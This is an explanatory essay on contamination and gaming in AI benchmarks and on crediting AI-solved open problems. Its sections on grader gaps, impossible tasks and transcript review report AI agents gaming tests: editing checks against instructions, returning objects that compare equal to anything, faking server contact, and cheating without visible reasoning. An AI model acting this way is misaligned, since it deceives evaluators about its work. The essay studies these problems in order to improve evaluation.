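Sharma and Chopra describe the benchmark as a test of "genuine reasoning", but the drop may reflect unfamiliarity more than a lack of reasoning. Most good programmers would also struggle to write Brainfuck from a manual. Sharma and Chopra reply that hard problems alone do not push models' scores close to zero, since models have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made new discoveries. This does not answer the objection, because the Python results had already shown that the problems were easy enough. We still don't know how hard the languages would be for a model that had seen as much Brainfuck as Python. Sharma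 and Chopra accept that finding out would take a controlled experiment, such as training some models on more of an invented language than others.

Their group's next study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), largely supports the objection. Six agents attempted the same problems in four of the languages, but this time they could run their programs as often as they liked and submit three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In the earlier study, GPT-5.4 scored no higher than 11.2% in any of these languages.

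The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate code in the strange language instead of writing it by hand. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte program that failed. It then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed. When the researchers banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

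GPT-5.4's low scores in the first study were therefore poor evidence that it could not reason. High scores are more informative, because an agent is unlikely to have memorized so many programs in languages that hardly anyone uses. The agent may still rely heavily on its knowledge of Python, which is reasonable for a programmer.

The gaps between agents are harder to interpret. On SWE-bench Verified, all six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%, but in the strange languages their averages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest average, despite scoring 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified. It may have memorised some of SWE-bench, or it may be good at programming in Python but bad at learning new languages.

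An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how specific such a weakness can be. Sonnet solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and written advice about using generators made no difference. When Sharma and colleagues gave it a library of general-purpose generator code, with no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. Sonnet could solve most of the problems with these tools but had not managed to build them itself.

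### Free answers instead of options

New or secret items do not prevent a model from guessing or using clues. Evaluators can detect clues by removing the input needed to solve an item, but answer options without clues are difficult to write. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose answers from the options alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag that other researchers made to correct its faults.

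They recommend removing the options and having the model write its own answer. A second model then decides whether this answer means the same as the reference answer, without having to solve the problem itself.

The researchers tested this on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, where a program can reliably check the answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on one model's answers, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

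| Method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 marks a free answer without the reference | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares a free answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| A much smaller model compares a free answer with the reference | 0.97 |

When the options were removed from GPQA Diamond questions that made sense without them, scores fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model tested scored 60%. Blind guessing explains only part of such a fall. Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 80% on four-option questions to about 73%, so guessing would account for about 7 points of a drop from 80% to 60%.

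Answer options also help a model catch its mistakes. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question directly, then try again if their answer is not on the list. A user who asks an open question provides no such check. The second attempts make responses longer, so multiple-choice tests cost about as much to run as free-answer tests marked by a second model, and sometimes more.

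The main drawback of removing the options is that many questions become unusable. More than half of those the researchers examined were too vague without options or had several correct answers, and the remaining ones were more often about science and technology. The researchers also did not test whether the AI marker would accept a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the AI marker. Removing the options also doesn't stop a model from writing down an answer it remembers.

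### Closing gaps in the grader

The remedy for grader gaming is often a better grader. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how Zhu, Kellermann and Kang repaired their benchmark, which tests whether agents can exploit real security faults in web applications.

In three tasks from one benchmark, the agent had to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves. An agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a complex task this way. When the researchers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, success rates fell by up to 10%.

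Nine other tasks required an attack that extracts data from a database by making it pause. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that never ran. After the researchers required agents to extract data from a particular column, success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

That figure may overstate how much agents benefited from the gap. Extracting data takes more work than making a database pause, so some agents may have carried out a real attack but failed the stricter test. The figures are also the largest drops, not averages.

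CAISI recommends similar repairs, such as deleting files that reveal the solution and adding checks the agent cannot see. But designers can only close the gaps they find, and a stronger model may find others.

### Tasks with no honest solution

An evaluator can measure gaming directly by including tasks that nobody can solve honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automated checks in SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench so that they contradict the written instructions. One version changes the expected result of a single check, for example from 4 to 5, and the other keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that both the official fix and the unchanged code failed each altered task.

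The agents had instructions to follow the written description, to stop and explain if a check conflicted with it, and not to edit the checks. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered check and 54% of those with contradictory checks. On LiveCodeBench, where each problem needs only a single file, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with one altered check.

Some agents edited the checks anyway. Others wrote a function that returned a different result each time it ran, or one that returned an object the program would treat as equal to anything.

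Pass rates depended heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory checks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench equivalent, letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the checks almost eliminated false passes, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks, where they had been using the checks to find honest mistakes.

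A 54% pass rate on impossible tasks does not mean that 54% of a model's ordinary passes are false, because ordinary tasks have honest solutions and models may game tests more often when they can't find one. A model that passes a task with one altered check may also have mistakenly treated the check as correct and the description as out of date.

Even a few impossible tasks can reveal gaming. If a model games 10% of them, a set of 20 has an 88% chance of catching it at least once. If it passes none of the 20, its true gaming rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The measured rate may also be too low if the model recognises the tasks as a trap.

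Newer models sometimes do much better on a similar test in mathematics. When MathArena gave models false statements to prove, GPT-6 Astra never presented a proof, though some other strong models still did. These results cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's because proofs and code offer different opportunities for gaming.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review can catch search-time leakage and grader gaming, including methods the designers did not foresee. CAISI's tool gives its AI reviewers a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what counts and what does not. The reviewers have to justify each accusation and cite the relevant messages, so that a person can check it quickly.

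When developing the tool, CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, because it is easier to discard false alarms than to find cases that nobody flagged. It found unclear rules by looking at cases where the reviewers disagreed. It also revised its instructions to agents, which had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about a security fault, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the software's source code. The new instructions allow this but forbid looking up attack code. With clearer rules, the reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

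Impossible tasks can be used to measure how many false passes reviewers miss, because every pass on such a task is known to be false. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the false passes on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. At those lower rates, the true number of false passes would be about 1.5 to 2.4 times the number detected.

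Reviewers also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal cheating, since Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for most of its cheating actions in the AI Security Institute's tests. Use of memory is even harder to detect, because a model can write a plausible derivation of an answer it remembers. Transcripts sometimes show recall, as GPT-5.2's did when it recalled the name of a Django parameter, but a transcript without such a sign is weak evidence that the model did not use memory.

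### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. If leaks were the main reason that benchmarks stop being useful, the private ones should have lasted longer.

They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are approaching its apparent ceiling. To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

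R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to separate, and near 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The researchers put the standard error at 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high.

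The standard error for MATH-500 is so large because they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, or about 22 here, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 500 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which they class as low. When they repeated the analysis with full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, though their order changed little. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

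The comparison of public and private benchmarks is also weak evidence about leaks, because it includes 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones. If keeping a benchmark private halved its chance of saturation, from one in two to one in four, at least two of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The index also does not measure how fast scores rose or whether they are too high. A leak that helped only the top model would widen its lead and make the benchmark look less saturated.

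LiveBench offers somewhat better evidence that benchmarks can saturate without leaks. It is updated regularly to limit contamination, yet its saturation index is 0.99, and would still be about 0.7 with the full test size. The top models scored only about 79%, so they still had room to improve.

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. They suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, even without a leak, and that small tests cannot separate models of similar ability. In the raw figures, the trend with age was modest and not statistically significant, with about 43% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. Models may also get similar scores because they have all learned to do the task, in which case saturation is a sign of success.

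None of this gives a single figure for how much of the rise in scores comes from leaks. For leading models in mathematics, the share is probably small, because they do well on recent problems and lost little or nothing on GSM1k, the private test matched to GSM8K. It may be large for some other models, such as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which could recite most of several benchmarks. Practice on the type of task may matter more than leaks, since it accounted for most of the improvement that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found among models trained with the same amount of computing power.

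### Which remedy works against which route

In the table, "blocks" means a remedy largely prevents a route, "reduces" means it makes the route harder or less rewarding, and "detects" means an evaluator can find at least some cases. The last column covers training and tuning for the test. None of these remedies stops a developer from publishing only its best results. To prevent that, someone else has to run the tests and report all the scores.

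| Remedy | Guessing | Clues | Memory | Search during the test | Grader gaming | Tuning by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh items | – | – | Blocks recall of the item, but not of similar ones | Reduces, until solutions are online | – | Reduces |
| Private items | – | – | Blocks, while secret | Blocks, while secret | – | Reduces |
| Unfamiliar languages | – | – | Reduces | Reduces | – | Reduces |
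| Removing the relevant input | – | Detects | Detects | – | – | – |
| Free answers | Reduces | Blocks clues in the options | – | – | – | – |
| No internet access | – | – | – | Blocks, unless the answer is in the test files | – | – |
| Stricter graders | – | – | – | – | Reduces | – |
| Tasks with no honest solution | – | – | – | – | Detects | – |
| Transcript review | – | – | Rarely detects | Detects | Detects | – |

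## Problems whose answer nobody knew

Fresh and private items limit who has seen the answer. An open problem has no answer for anyone to see, and an answer that does not exist cannot have leaked. This is the best reply to the worry about leakage, and in 2026 AI systems solved enough open problems to make it a serious one. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody had the answer before the system produced it.
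2. Somebody has checked, independently of the system, that the answer is correct.
3. The system did the work, not the people using it.

If all three hold, the system solved the problem, and one success can be stronger evidence of ability than a long test. Suppose that a capable system can solve one in 20 open problems by itself, and that an incapable one succeeds only when an existing solution has reached it, which is equally likely to happen to the capable one. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, a single success multiplies the odds that the system is capable by about 500. If the chance is 30%, because the problem is obscure and an old journal may contain a solution, a success multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

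This applies to proofs and methods, but not to a bare "true" or "false", which is as easy to guess for an open conjecture as for an exam question.

### Open problems solved in 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps, and in decades of research nobody had lowered that exponent. The standard method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps, and nobody had lowered that exponent either. Many computer scientists assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and used these assumptions to argue that other problems were hard too.

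*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring overheads, so the result matters for theory and not for speed.

An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a single session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

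Most of the ideas behind the new algorithm were decades old. Both problems reduce to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Fast multiplication methods normally compute every entry. The new algorithm modifies a method from 1982 to skip operations needed only for unwanted entries. Knowing the older ideas was evidently not enough, since the two researchers had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed.

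The evidence that the result is correct is very strong. Claude proved the main theorems again in the proof-checking language Lean. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different fast algorithm for 3SUM with whole numbers, so the old assumption about that problem would be false even if the first proof had a flaw.

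On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

One of the papers rules out a large region where exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could have existed. The hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved it.

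djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Counterexamples, which a machine can look for by trying many cases, made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they accounted for a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

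Memory plays a part in this work. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems but still called the solutions "deeply creative". If the model learned the trick from Sauer's papers and worked out where else to apply it, it used memory as a mathematician would.

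### Unpublished problems with known answers

Unlike an open problem, an unpublished problem has an answer that somebody knows. The two can look alike because a model cannot look up the answer to either.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to give a new answer. One problem, about black holes, adapts a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, a mistake that a test with the original problem would have missed.

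With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for under $3 each on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without it, both got 46. The researchers ran each agent only once in each condition, so these small differences may be due to chance. Many of the problems need formulas that the agents could not look up without web access, so the researchers conclude from the similar scores that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

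Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks, because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. The best evidence against a leak is that Astra correctly answered several problems that the experts had got wrong. The researchers at first marked these answers wrong, then discovered subtle errors in the reference solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, so it cannot have copied them from the original ones.

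Known answers also make failures more informative. People had already solved every problem in the collection, so a wrong answer counts against the agent. A failure on an open problem is harder to interpret because the problem may be too hard for anyone.

But problems with known answers test a narrower ability. These problems extend existing results with known techniques, and the researchers advised contributors to publish important new results instead of submitting them. Astra's score is good evidence that it can carry out well-defined research calculations, but much weaker evidence that it could find a method experts had missed, as Claude did with 3SUM.

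### When someone already had the answer

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved some that had been open for decades. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he had not seen a solution. The Decoder reports that the researchers retracted or amended their claims.

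In that case, the literature already contained complete solutions. GPT-5 contributed the search, which was useful because it found papers that the curator of the list had missed. It is unknown whether GPT-5 could have solved any of the problems without those papers.

The labels on Bloom's list were already unreliable before anyone used GPT-5 on it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier. It is much safer to assume that nobody knew the answer to a problem like 3SUM, because many experts were working on it and a large body of theory depended on it.

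This episode is also not a good reason to dismiss later results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the proof as the first by AI that a top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had done it alone.

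The Yang–Mills case raises the separate question of how much of a new result the system contributed. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that the theory, without matter particles, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

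OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who kept it private while they checked it. A computer could confirm that the formal proof was valid, but people had to decide whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish the announced one. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

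The system built on earlier work and added a completed proof of existence, so the missing credit does not make this a leaked answer. It is unclear how large a step the system took. If the earlier researchers had done nearly all the difficult work, the proof is still correct, but it is weaker evidence of originality than the fame of the problem suggests. The committee's statement does not name the earlier work or estimate how much it contributed.

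In biology, a result can be new to the literature even though another team already has it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the system was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

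Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Mestre is right about the match, the first premise fails, because the Copenhagen team had the finding first. Anthropic's agents could still have found it independently, since both groups had access to the DNA databases, and two teams that search the same data for similar things will sometimes find the same thing. The agents at least searched a great deal of data quickly. Nobody has established whether any information passed from the Copenhagen conversations to the project, or how closely people directed the agents.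 In early October, the enzyme system's function was also still unknown.

### Failures, selection and human help

A solved problem shows that a system can succeed, but not how often it does. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model produced results on 372 of them, about 9%, and fully solved about 6%. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45%. The rate probably depends on which problems the developer chooses and how much computing power it uses on each. The October results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far less than OpenAI had used for some earlier results.

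Publishing only the successes does less harm here than with benchmark scores, because a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it. It does harm when readers mistake a list of successes for a typical sample.

Using lists that existed before the attempts, such as Hilbert's problems or the Millennium problems, helps guard against picking problems because AI happened to solve them. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) discusses this approach but calls it a crude measure. Djbinder's ranking by mentions offers similar protection. However, developers have good reason to aim at famous problems, so progress on those may be faster than on the questions most mathematicians work on.

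The third premise, that the system did the work, is often the hardest to check. It clearly holds for Claude's session on 3SUM, because nobody intervened. For OpenAI's October release, outsiders can read the prompts for only ten of the results. If a prompt does more than state the problem, for example by suggesting which technique to try, the most important idea may have come from the prompt rather than the model.

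Epoch AI maintains a benchmark of open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It refused to count one solution after an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. The rule may exclude some problems that AI largely solved, but it makes the remaining cases better evidence of AI ability.

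Successes in mathematics are also a poor guide to how well a model will do on tasks that nobody can check reliably. A developer can run a model on thousands of problems and use Lean to reject the invalid proofs, so a model that usually fails can still produce a steady supply of correct results. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents are bad at choosing interesting research questions and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck, though they could not measure this. No program can reject a dull research question, or a poor treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses. The person who asked for the question or plan has to judge it, and may not find out for years whether it was any good.
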